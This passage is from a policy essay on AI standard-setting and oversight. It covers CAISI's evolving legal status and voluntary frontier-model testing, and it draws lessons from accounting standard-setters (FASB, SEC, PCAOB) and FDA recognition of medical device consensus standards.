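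State legislators have given NIST's AI framework legal weight, although NIST cannot enforce it. As enacted in 2024, Colorado's law on high-risk AI offered a defence to companies that discovered and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with the framework or a comparable one. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect. A 2025 Texas law protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the framework's generative AI supplement or another recognised framework. Also in 2025, Montana told operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to consider the NIST framework when writing their risk policies. In each state, the framework helps a company show that it behaved responsibly, and state officials bring the cases.

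These provisions refer to the latest version of NIST's text so, unlike with incorporation by reference, a revision by NIST can change a company's defence in Texas without a vote by Texas legislators. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The White House asked for this change on political grounds, and a state that automatically adopts NIST's revisions exposes its own law to such pressure.

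### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI, and now CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023, just after an executive order on AI safety. The institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. Lutnick emphasised national security and the burden of foreign regulation on American companies, but the center continued the testing.

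In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public could not yet use. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. An outside verifier would need this access for the biological-weapons test. The same announcement describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI.

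Less than a month later, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the most important decisions to other agencies. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and that section of the order cannot be read as authority for a mandatory licence. The order names no role for CAISI, as Axios' *AI+ Government* pointed out. It requires only consultation with the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST's director.

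Companies had an interest in keeping the review short. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that they had argued a longer review would slow product releases. A May draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final length of 30 days was a compromise.

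The order also has the NSA both set a threshold and decide which models cross it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that nobody outside the process can catch the NSA's mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres assess the tests, while security agencies keep the final decision, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The NSA has a good claim to the technical work because few organisations know more about cyberattacks. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass. However, Shumow and Ferguson could find the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the text, and outsiders can't examine a classified threshold that way.

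The White House finalised its voluntary AI testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later refused to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

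CAISI has meanwhile become less stable and less open. One director left within days of being hired in April. A second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). An official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been filling in. In June, the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

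By late October the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though much of the legislation and commentary still uses CAISI. In November, an Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), cited two anonymous former officials who said the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center influence and money.

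The center still published some work, although the story also said that it had stopped publishing its research. In July it issued NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment of a Chinese model with its British counterpart. In October Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 24 November the center requested comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, the quantity at issue in the biological-weapons test, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) set a deadline of 22 February. The center can still help write standards, but public information about how American models perform has become scarce.

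### What CAISI may legally do

As of early December 2026, CAISI is still an office that the executive branch created within NIST. Congress has funded it, but no authorising bill appears to have become law, and a Commerce Secretary could rename or reorganise it again. CAISI can publish voluntary guidance and test models that developers choose to provide, but it cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine a developer.

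Two bills would give the center a firmer legal basis without giving it enforcement powers. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced in February by two Republicans and two Democrats, would make it a permanent center for voluntary best practices. Only the center and the company involved could see material the company marked confidential. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and let it sign voluntary testing agreements. The House Science Committee approved that bill unanimously on 25 June but postponed the funding question, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Broader proposals, such as the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, would make the center part of a larger regulatory system.

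The House bill would protect the center's existence better than its independence. The Commerce Secretary would choose the director, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The director would have to consult AI developers before publishing any standards, but could decide whether to publish an evaluation. The center would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

### Would consequences drive developers away?

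Both bills are based on the assumption that developers will share less if sharing can hurt them. The House version goes further and would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information that a developer had shared with the center to regulate the developer's related activities. If a model counts as information, this might stop even a separate enforcer from acting on the center's test results. A regulator could probably still use its existing reporting powers, because the bill would not change existing reporting requirements, but the two provisions could easily lead to a lawsuit.

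American aviation offers good evidence for the bills' assumption. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own safety mistakes. Many distrusted the offer because the FAA could also suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports and began removing names, while the FAA promised limited protection from penalties. The scheme has since received more than two million reports. Both NASA's separation from the enforcer and the legal protection mattered.

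Events in 2026 gave developers a reason for caution too. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by 13 June Anthropic had said it would disable two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the government imposed export controls on them. Nothing public links that order to CAISI's tests, but a developer might reasonably wonder whether a dangerous test result at one government office could lead to an order from another. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that Congress consider how the suspension would affect industry's compliance with the voluntary scheme. The known testing agreements all predate the suspension, so they don't show its effect.

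The evidence on the other side comes from NIST's own work. Manufacturers send encryption products and voting machines for testing even though failure can cost them sales, because they can't reach certain customers without a certificate. They cooperate because refusing is expensive. A simple calculation shows the difference. Let b be the value of testing to a developer, m the cost of refusing it, q the chance of a bad result and L the loss that a bad result would cause. The developer cooperates if

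b + m > qL.

Suppose the benefit of cooperating, b, is 10 and the loss from a bad result, L, is 100. If developers lose nothing by refusing, they stop cooperating once they expect a bad result more than 10% of the time. If they lose 40 by refusing, they continue up to 50%. So in a voluntary scheme with serious consequences for bad results, the developers with the most dangerous models leave first, and the remaining results look reassuring.

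In 2002, after the collapse of the World Trade Center, Congress authorised NIST to investigate serious building failures. NIST can subpoena evidence but cannot fine the builder, and courts may not use its reports in lawsuits for damages. Congress could treat frontier models similarly by requiring developers to submit them to CAISI for testing and leaving penalties to another agency. That agency would need to be able to act on a failed test, which the House bill might prevent. A narrower protection could cover mistakes that developers report voluntarily, as in aviation, but not the results of mandatory tests.

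## What does the split between accounting standard-setters and the SEC show?

NIST often has to wait for another institution to adopt its standards, and sometimes none does. American accounting rules, by contrast, have had a permanent enforcer for more than 50 years. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body with seven members, writes the rules that companies follow when they report their profits, assets and debts. The SEC makes public companies obey those rules and can overrule FASB. For the auditors who check these companies' accounts, a single body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has both written and enforced the rules since 2002.

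### Two failed standard-setters and a third attempt

Congress gave the SEC authority over public companies' accounts in the 1930s, but in 1938 the commission chose to rely mainly on rules written by the accounting profession. The profession's first rule-writing committee, which lasted until 1959, had part-time members, mostly from accounting firms. It issued 51 bulletins but often allowed several treatments of the same transaction, so two identical companies could report quite different profits.

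Its successor, the Accounting Principles Board, also relied on unpaid members who kept their regular jobs. In 1962 Congress introduced a tax credit for companies that bought equipment, and the board told companies to spread the benefit over the equipment's life instead of booking it all as immediate profit. Several of the largest accounting firms refused to hold their clients to this rule. The SEC then allowed both methods, and in 1964 the board did too. When the board tried again to require spreading in 1971, Congress passed a law letting companies choose.

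That year the profession asked a group led by Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, to design a replacement. FASB opened in 1973 with seven full-time, paid members who had to leave their previous employers. A separate foundation appointed them and raised FASB's money. FASB publishes each proposal as an exposure draft and invites comments before it votes. In December 1973 the SEC announced that it would treat FASB's standards as authoritative.

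FASB has no investigators, but the SEC's staff review companies' filings, can make a company correct its accounts, and can take it to court. The SEC can also regularly tell FASB about loopholes through a task force that FASB created in 1984 to settle urgent questions about new kinds of transactions. The SEC's chief accountant attends its meetings as an observer. Australia's energy rule-maker and regulator had no comparable link close enough to stop them from repeating each other's consultations.

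### Who pays FASB, and who can overrule it?

FASB originally depended on sales of its publications and on donations from accounting firms and companies, which gave the regulated industry an obvious means of pressure. In 2001 Enron, the energy company that collapsed that December, considered giving $500,000 over five years to the foundation behind the international accounting standards. According to an email from Enron's auditor, the company's chief accounting officer wanted to know whether the money would bring access to the rule-writing.

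The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after frauds at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, replaced the donations with a compulsory fee. Each public company pays a share based on its market value. As the SEC explains, the total fee can't exceed FASB's recoverable budget expenses. The industry can no longer withhold money from FASB, but the SEC reviews the fee every year and so has some influence over FASB's budget.

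To be recognised under the Act, a standard-setter must also have a majority of trustees who have had no ties to accounting firms for at least two years, and it must be able to change its standards promptly by majority vote. In a policy statement, the SEC (2003) found that FASB met the Act's conditions, and it recognised FASB's standards as "generally accepted", which gave them legal standing under the Act. The SEC added that FASB must use "independent judgment" to keep its standards free from bias. But under the Act, the SEC can still write accounting principles itself or recognise additional private bodies.

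At least once, the SEC has used this reserve power to make a rule more lenient. In 1977 FASB told all oil and gas companies to use a single method of accounting for exploration, which required them to deduct the cost of dry wells from profit immediately. Smaller companies objected that their profits would look worse and that investors would leave. In 1978 the SEC allowed a second method that made profits look better, and began work on a third of its own, which it later abandoned. Oil and gas companies can still choose between two methods. A reserve power over AI standards could likewise let a regulator spare developers from a test that an independent committee had deliberately made strict.

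### Stock options and the retreat of 1994

A stock option lets an employee buy the company's shares later at a price fixed today. In the early 1990s, accounting rules usually let a company pay staff in options without deducting anything from its profits. FASB proposed in June 1993 that companies estimate the options' value and deduct it.

Technology companies led the opposition, with support from other large employers and the biggest accounting firms. They argued that nobody could value the options reliably and that the change would hurt start-ups. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a non-binding resolution against the proposal. Senator Joe Lieberman then introduced a bill that would have required the SEC to approve every FASB standard. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, feared for FASB's survival and urged it to back down, which he later called a serious mistake.

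FASB dropped the requirement in December 1994. Its 1995 standard encouraged companies to deduct the cost of stock options but let them disclose it in a footnote instead, and almost every large company chose the footnote. Options became an even larger part of executive pay over the next few years.

After Enron, FASB tried again. In July 2004 the House voted 312 to 111 to limit the deduction to options held by a company's five highest-paid executives. The Senate did not take up the bill, and FASB required the full deduction that December. Its new compulsory funding probably helped, but so did public anger over the scandals and support from the SEC and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. The international accounting board had issued a similar standard in February, which made it harder to claim that options were impossible to value.

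### Three weeks to change a rule

In the 2008 financial crisis, banks held mortgage securities that hardly anyone would buy. FASB's rules required them to report many of these at fair value, meaning the price they would fetch in an orderly sale today. Banks complained that the only available prices came from panicked sellers and exaggerated the banks' losses. Congress asked the SEC to study the problem, and in December 2008 the SEC's staff advised keeping fair value but improving the guidance. The staff found little evidence that the rules had caused that year's bank failures.

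On 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to change the rules within three weeks or face legislation. FASB published proposals five days later, allowed about two weeks for comments, and voted on 2 April. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that 31 financial companies and trade groups had spent $27.6 million on lobbying that quarter, on this and other subjects.

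The new guidance gave companies more freedom to disregard prices from distressed sales. FASB also let a bank that did not expect to sell a bond exclude from reported profit the part of the bond's fall in value that did not reflect expected defaults. This change passed by three votes to two. Wells Fargo reported that the changes added $4.4 billion to its capital. In 2010 FASB proposed extending fair value to ordinary bank loans. It received more than 2,000 letters, most of them hostile, and dropped the proposal in early 2011.

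The guidance was defensible, since the price in a forced sale can be a poor measure of value. The timetable is harder to defend, because FASB would normally have spent months on a change of this size, and bank customers and investors had very little time to organise a reply.

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), the London body whose standards most other countries use, also gave in to political pressure. In October 2008, after the European Union threatened an exemption from its rules, the IASB let banks reclassify assets to avoid reporting them at fair value. It skipped public consultation and let banks backdate the change to July.

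The earlier capture calculation left out this kind of pressure, which can weaken a sound standard even when industry has captured neither body. If politicians weaken a sound standard 20% of the time under either arrangement, the single agency's failure rate rises from 30% to 44%. The rate for two bodies with an 80% reserve power and 50% exposure rises from 24% to 39%. Separation keeps most of its small advantage but doesn't protect against political pressure, because the same legislators have power over both bodies.

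### Influence without a public fight

Karthik Ramanna, an accounting scholar, has studied the less visible ways companies influence FASB. The best-known of these studies is a 2008 paper on goodwill, the amount a company pays for another business above the value of that business's identifiable assets. In 1999 FASB proposed abolishing a merger method that kept goodwill out of the accounts. After members of Congress objected, FASB still abolished the method but no longer required companies to write goodwill down every year. Companies would instead write it down only when they themselves estimated that it had lost value.

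Ramanna compared companies' political donations with their letters to FASB. Companies that wanted to keep the old merger method were linked by donations to the members of Congress who pressured FASB. The same companies then lobbied for the new goodwill test, and support was stronger among those with more room to manipulate it. This pattern fits a political bargain, although it can't prove what FASB's members were thinking. Ramanna and Ross Watts later examined companies whose market value had stayed below their book value for two years, a strong sign that goodwill had lost value. About 70% of them had not written down their goodwill.

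The backgrounds of board members may matter too. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, studied 149 exposure drafts from 1973 to 2007 and the careers of all 39 FASB members and 41 SEC commissioners of the period. They asked who favoured "relevant" accounting, which helps investors value a company today, over "reliable" accounting, which others can verify. Fair values are often more relevant than historical costs but less reliable.

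To measure this, the study used 908 comment letters from the largest audit firms. A letter scored close to 1 if it warned of lower reliability in its opening lines and 0 if it never raised the issue. Praise for greater relevance was scored the same way. When the share of FASB members from investment banking or investment management was one standard deviation higher, the reliability score rose by only about 0.05 (74% of its 0.07 average) and the relevance score by about 0.03 (73% of its 0.04 average). Members from audit firms had no clear effect.

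The results for finance backgrounds held up when Allen and Ramanna removed each board member in turn, and when two research assistants judged 126 of the drafts instead. The finance share of the board rose from zero in the mid-1990s to just under 30% in 2007, which may partly explain the spread of fair-value accounting. But Allen and Ramanna can't distinguish capture from sincere belief. Finance was growing throughout the period, and the industry may have influenced who got appointed.

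An AI standards board would face a similar choice. An expert's judgement of how much a model helps with a biological attack may be more relevant than a score on a multiple-choice test, but two experts may disagree. A board drawn mostly from AI companies and one drawn mostly from biosecurity laboratories could choose different tests, both acting in good faith.

Investors have long complained that they have too few seats at FASB and its foundation. A letter published in *Repairing the US Financial Reporting System* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) called for investor majorities at both. At the time, two of FASB's seven members and seven of the foundation's 18 trustees had investor backgrounds, according to Thomson Reuters' *Former Chairman Dispute Claims That FASB Does Not Have Enough Investor Representation*. Former chairmen rejected the criticism, but full-time jobs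 for board members and compulsory funding had not settled the argument about whose experience should count.

### Do better standards help without better enforcement?

Many countries adopted the IASB's standards, known as IFRS, at about the same time, but only some of them also strengthened enforcement. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) used this difference to find out which reform had helped investors. The sample covered 56 countries from 2001 to 2009 and contained 613,752 observations, each of one company in one quarter.

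They measured liquidity, which is how cheaply and easily investors can trade a company's shares. Better financial information should improve liquidity because traders worry less that the other side knows something they don't. The first measure was the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell. The second measure combined the spread with the share of days on which the price did not move, the effect of trades on the price, and an estimate of total trading costs.

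A survey of securities regulators, specialists at the accounting firm PwC and a few academics found that Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK substantially changed their enforcement just as IFRS became compulsory. For example, their regulators began checking companies' accounts without waiting for complaints.

| Group | Changed standards? | Strengthened enforcement? | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
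| Companies in the five countries | Yes | Yes, at the same time | Rose by 18–23% |
| Companies elsewhere in the EU | Yes | Not at that time | No clear change |
| IFRS countries outside the EU | Yes | Not at that time | No clear change |
| Companies in the five countries that already used IFRS | No | Yes | Rose |
| Companies in Japan | No | Yes | Rose |

The gain in liquidity was worth between $0.35 million and $1.5 million a year in trading costs for the average company, depending on the measure, and between $0.11 million and $0.29 million for the median company. Good institutions alone did not explain the gain. Australia, for instance, already had a respectable enforcement system, and its liquidity did not improve significantly when it adopted IFRS.

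This is the strongest evidence in accounting that new standards may achieve little without an effective enforcer. The standards may still have mattered, since enforcers may need good standards to work with, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge. Other reforms that came with the enforcement changes, such as new rules for auditors, may also have contributed to the benefit. *The Effects of Mandatory IFRS Adoption in the EU*, a review by the British accountancy body ICAEW, likewise found it unclear how much of the benefit came from the standards. Christensen and colleagues also didn't test whether one body should both write and enforce standards. In the countries that adopted IFRS, the IASB wrote the standards and other bodies enforced them.

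Liquidity is also a poor measure of whether an enforcer will catch a serious fraud. Germany's reform relied on a private panel, backed by the financial regulator, to examine companies' accounts. In 2019 the regulator asked the panel to look into the payments company Wirecard. The panel put very few staff on the case and had not finished when Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 with €1.9 billion missing. Germany later made the regulator solely responsible for these examinations. A biological-weapons test needs an enforcer that can catch the rare, deliberate cheat, and average improvements in liquidity across hundreds of companies are little evidence of that ability.

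### Why Congress put audit regulation in one body

Before 2002, the accounting profession wrote its own auditing standards, and large audit firms reviewed one another. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. In January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed a review by its rival Deloitte. Congress concluded that the profession could not police itself.

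The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the PCAOB power to register the auditors of public companies, write auditing standards, inspect firms and punish them. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. Inspectors who see the same mistake in many audits can tell their colleagues to revise the standard. The PCAOB only partly integrates standard-setting and enforcement, because the SEC appoints its members, approves its standards and budget, and reviews its penalties.

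The PCAOB found that in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The share fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% at the four largest firms. Inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the sample was not random, and a weak audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. But there had been little sign of failures on this scale under the old system of mutual review. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found in 2020 that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once PCAOB inspections had begun, which suggests that they trusted the numbers more.

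Combining standard-setting and enforcement in the PCAOB did not make revision fast. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the profession's existing standards as a temporary measure, and more than 20 years later it was still replacing some of them. Combining the two jobs also did not stop industry from getting inside information. Between 2015 and 2017 the audit firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff then rechecked the paperwork for some of those audits. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges. A frontier developer that hired a government tester could similarly learn the contents of a secret test and train its model to pass.

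### The attempt to merge the PCAOB into the SEC

In 2025 the House passed a tax bill that would have transferred the PCAOB's duties to the SEC within a year of enactment, according to Accounting Today's *House tax bill includes provision eliminating PCAOB*. That June the Byrd Rule, which keeps non-budgetary measures out of such bills in the Senate, blocked the provision (Bramwell, 2025, *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*), and Congress dropped it from the final law. SEC chairman Paul Atkins had said the commission could handle the work. But the PCAOB cost about $400 million a year, and the SEC had found only $100 million in savings. Atkins acknowledged the gap in testimony (Roland, 2025, *US SEC’s Atkins acknowledges $300 million shortfall in absorbing PCAOB*).

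The SEC could still change a great deal without Congress. In January 2026 it appointed four new members to the PCAOB's five-member board, including a chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner at the audit firm Ernst & Young (Thomson Reuters, *Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back to Basics*, 2026). It also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and the chairman's pay by 52% (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*, 2026).

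The new leadership soon turned to both jobs. In June, Logothetis set out plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The PCAOB also proposed dropping some quality-control standards from 2024, including a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). By late August it was planning to close the office that represented investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In early October the PCAOB was still operating separately and had updated its agenda after its first public consultation on it (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

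Some of these changes may be sensible. Atkins says the PCAOB's mission "remains crucial" (CFO Dive, 2026), and new administrations have replaced its members before. But a single round of appointments gave new people control of the standards, the inspections and the penalties. The SEC cannot replace FASB's members this way, because the foundation's trustees choose them. It would instead have to overrule FASB's standards openly or withdraw its recognition of FASB.

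### Gadinis's proposal for AI

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wants to apply the accounting model to frontier AI. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that the president would control any new AI agency, since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left almost no federal agency independent of the White House. He would instead have an independent board write a standard for frontier developers and have auditors check whether each developer followed it.

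Gadinis points out that developers already publish safety frameworks, review risky projects internally and let outsiders test some models before release. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But developers lack an independent check against a common standard, and company law doesn't provide one. Directors' duty of oversight "requires attention without specifying conclusions", according to slides for Gadinis's talk *Corporate Law IS AI Law*.

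The model is the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Its predecessor, founded in 1973 by national accounting bodies, was what Gadinis calls "a club". The SEC would not recognise its rules unless it changed, and in 2001 the IASB replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the IASB's standards. Since 2009 a monitoring board of public authorities has overseen the foundation. It approves the foundation's trustees, who appoint the IASB's members, so what Gadinis describes as a veto over who sits on the IASB is indirect.

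This design would fix a weakness in company frameworks, since a developer could no longer rewrite the standard it had to meet. But it would not remove politics as thoroughly as Gadinis suggests. The IASB had been formally independent for seven years when it suspended its own procedures in October 2008. FASB's standards bind American companies because the SEC recognises and enforces them, and according to Gadinis the SEC answers to the president. A president who disliked an AI standard could tell the enforcer to ignore it without interfering with the board. Legislators could reduce this risk by naming the board in the statute, guaranteeing its funding, and letting state officials enforce the standard as well.

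### How well does the accounting model fit AI?

Financial statements have many expert readers, including investors, lenders and analysts. They lose money when the numbers are misleading, so they have reason to study the rules and complain about bad ones. Even so, they struggled to match the companies' influence at FASB. A biological-weapons test protects the general public, most of whom will never read a test report. Business customers and insurers may care whether a model is reliable, but they would bear little of the harm from an epidemic. An AI board would therefore need to reserve seats for people who represent the public and pay them to do the work.

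AI also has far fewer companies to fund a standard-setter. FASB's fee comes from thousands of businesses with different interests, and banks may oppose a rule that manufacturers don't care about. If six frontier developers funded an AI board equally, each would provide about 17% of its income, and all six might oppose the same test. A compulsory fee would stop them from withholding the money but not from lobbying together.

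Accountants have used double-entry bookkeeping for more than 500 years and broadly agree on what an asset is, though they still argue about how to value one. AI safety specialists do not yet agree on how much uplift is dangerous or how to measure it. An AI board would often have to invent a method before it could set a standard, while FASB could choose between established methods of accounting for stock options.

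An auditor can also check a company's records against other people's, for example by writing to its bank to verify a balance. Wirecard's missing money shows what can happen when nobody gets a proper answer. No outside party holds an equivalent record of how hard a developer tried to bring out a model's biological knowledge. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that AI oversight will come too late unless developers keep records as they work and somebody independent verifies them. A standard could require developers to log every test, including abandoned ones, and let the auditor rerun a sample.

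*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in established auditing industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception. The higher levels would require deep access to confidential information, and auditors would become attractive hires, as the PCAOB's inspectors were for KPMG.

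Somebody would also have to inspect the AI auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who would do this under the White House's AI accord. Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because he runs a company that sells AI assurance, but the question is fair given Andersen's record. Developers that choose and pay their own auditors could favour lenient ones. A public body could assign auditors to developers, or inspect the auditors' work as the PCAOB does.

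Speed may be the hardest part of the accounting model to adapt to AI. FASB and the IASB began a joint project on revenue in 2002, published the standard in 2014, and gave American public companies until 2018 to apply it. FASB can move faster on smaller matters, and issued 12 updates in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Accounting Board Needs to Define Stablecoins, Clarify AI in 2026* (2026). *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues that fixed AI standards go out of date so quickly that permanent boards should keep revising them. FASB's urgent-issues task force may be a better precedent for such a board than its main process. A similar task force for AI could issue a temporary test within weeks, take comments while developers used it, and let it expire unless the full board confirmed it.

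## What do medical device consensus standards show?

Most medical device standards are optional, unlike FASB's standards, which bind every American public company. Committees of manufacturers, engineers, doctors and officials write the device standards, and the FDA decides which ones it will accept as evidence. The FDA also reviews devices before sale and acts against dangerous ones. European manufacturers follow many of the same standards, but private companies certify their devices, and a fraud involving breast implants showed how little those companies were required to check.

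### From a committee's draft to a device on sale

A company that makes a skin patch for monitoring heart rate would probably use ISO 10993-1 to show that the patch will not harm the skin. ISO 10993-1 is the main international standard on whether a device's materials are safe for the body. A committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, writes each edition.

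Under section 514(c) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA decides whether to recognise a standard. The U.S. Code's *Performance standards* allows anyone to request recognition and requires the FDA to decide within 60 days whether to recognise all, part or none of the standard, and to publish its reasons. The FDA can withdraw recognition later. According to older FDA slides, recognition takes effect immediately, without the comment period that a regulation would need. This saves time, but a patient group that dislikes a standard has to object in the standards committee or after the FDA has recognised it.

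The company then declares that its patch conforms. The FDA must accept the declaration unless the company's data fail to support it or the standard does not apply to the patch. It can demand the data at any time. Under the text of the Act published by the LSU Law Center, a device that does not meet the recognised standard its maker claims to follow counts as adulterated, and selling an adulterated device is illegal.

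Finally, the FDA reviews the patch, unless it belongs to a low-risk type that is exempt. Most reviewed devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA seldom clears a device solely because it meets standards. It can refuse clearance, and it can order a recall or ban a device on sale that proves dangerous.

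The FDA's list of recognised standards is long and changes often. *Unpacking Averages CDRH Recognition of Consensus Standards Appears to Overlook Software* (2024), by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, counted 1,671 standards on 20 September 2024 and 1,552 less than three weeks later, after the FDA had removed some. In Compliance's *FDA Updates List of Recognized Consensus Standards* reports that the FDA has recognised more than 1,700 since 1997.

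The FDA can also write a binding standard itself, but it has hardly ever done so. It would have to take comments for at least 60 days and then usually wait a year before the standard took effect. However, it has made at least one outside standard compulsory. Its rule on manufacturers' quality systems has incorporated ISO 13485:2016 since 2 February 2026, according to FDA slides published by IMDRF (2026), an international forum of device regulators. That edition was about ten years old when the FDA began enforcing it.

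### What the FDA left out of one standard

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10993-1 in November 2025, and the FDA recognised all but two parts of it. One of the excluded parts was the phrase "consumer products or", in a clause on low-risk devices that touch only healthy skin. *The FDA's Recognition of ISO 10993-1:2025*, by the device-testing company NAMSA, explains that the phrase conflicted with the FDA's own guidance, which lists materials the agency considers safe for such devices. Consumer products contain many materials that are not on the list. The maker of the heart patch therefore can't assume that a plastic is low-risk just because watch straps contain it.

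The FDA also rejected all of clause 6.9, which covers estimating the likelihood and severity of biological harm. The consultancy Exponent (2026) reports that the FDA again saw a conflict. The FDA had treated related standards similarly. According to Exponent (2023), it recognised a 2023 standard on assessing toxic substances except for four minor parts, two of which contained errors in the text.

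These exclusions are good evidence that the FDA's reserve power works in practice. Someone at the agency had to read the clause closely enough to see what three words would allow. The earlier capture calculation depended on r, the chance that an honest enforcer blocks a weak standard, and r is likely to be high where the enforcer employs people who can read standards this closely. With partial recognition, however, a company that sells in several countries may have to justify the same material in two ways.

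### Private laboratories under FDA supervision

A good standard achieves little if manufacturers test their devices badly. The FDA's Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) is meant to make private testing more reliable. Five accreditation bodies check laboratories against an international standard for competent testing, and the FDA then decides whether to admit each laboratory to the scheme. A manufacturer that hires an admitted laboratory sends the FDA a declaration and a summary of the results instead of complete test reports. The FDA does not normally question the laboratory's methods, but it can audit the laboratory and expel it from the scheme.

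ASCA started slowly, with only five submissions in 2022, according to In Compliance's *FDA Releases ASCA Annual Report for 2022*. The FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Consolidated Pilot Final Report* and *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Annual Report Calendar Year 2025* show that use has grown since and that reviewers have found fewer problems.

| | Pilot, to November 2023 | 2025 |
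|---|---|---|
| Submissions with a summary test report | 35 | 136 |
| Submissions with deficiencies | 13 (37%) | 7 (5%) |
| Submissions for which the FDA requested complete reports | 2 (6%) | 1 (0.7%) |

The improvement is encouraging, although the FDA is assessing its own scheme. Some of the pilot's deficiencies were clerical, such as a missing signature. Others were more serious, including absent safety tests and doubt about whether the laboratory had tested the finished device. The scheme also remains small, as the FDA receives thousands of 510(k) submissions a year and only 123 used ASCA in 2025.

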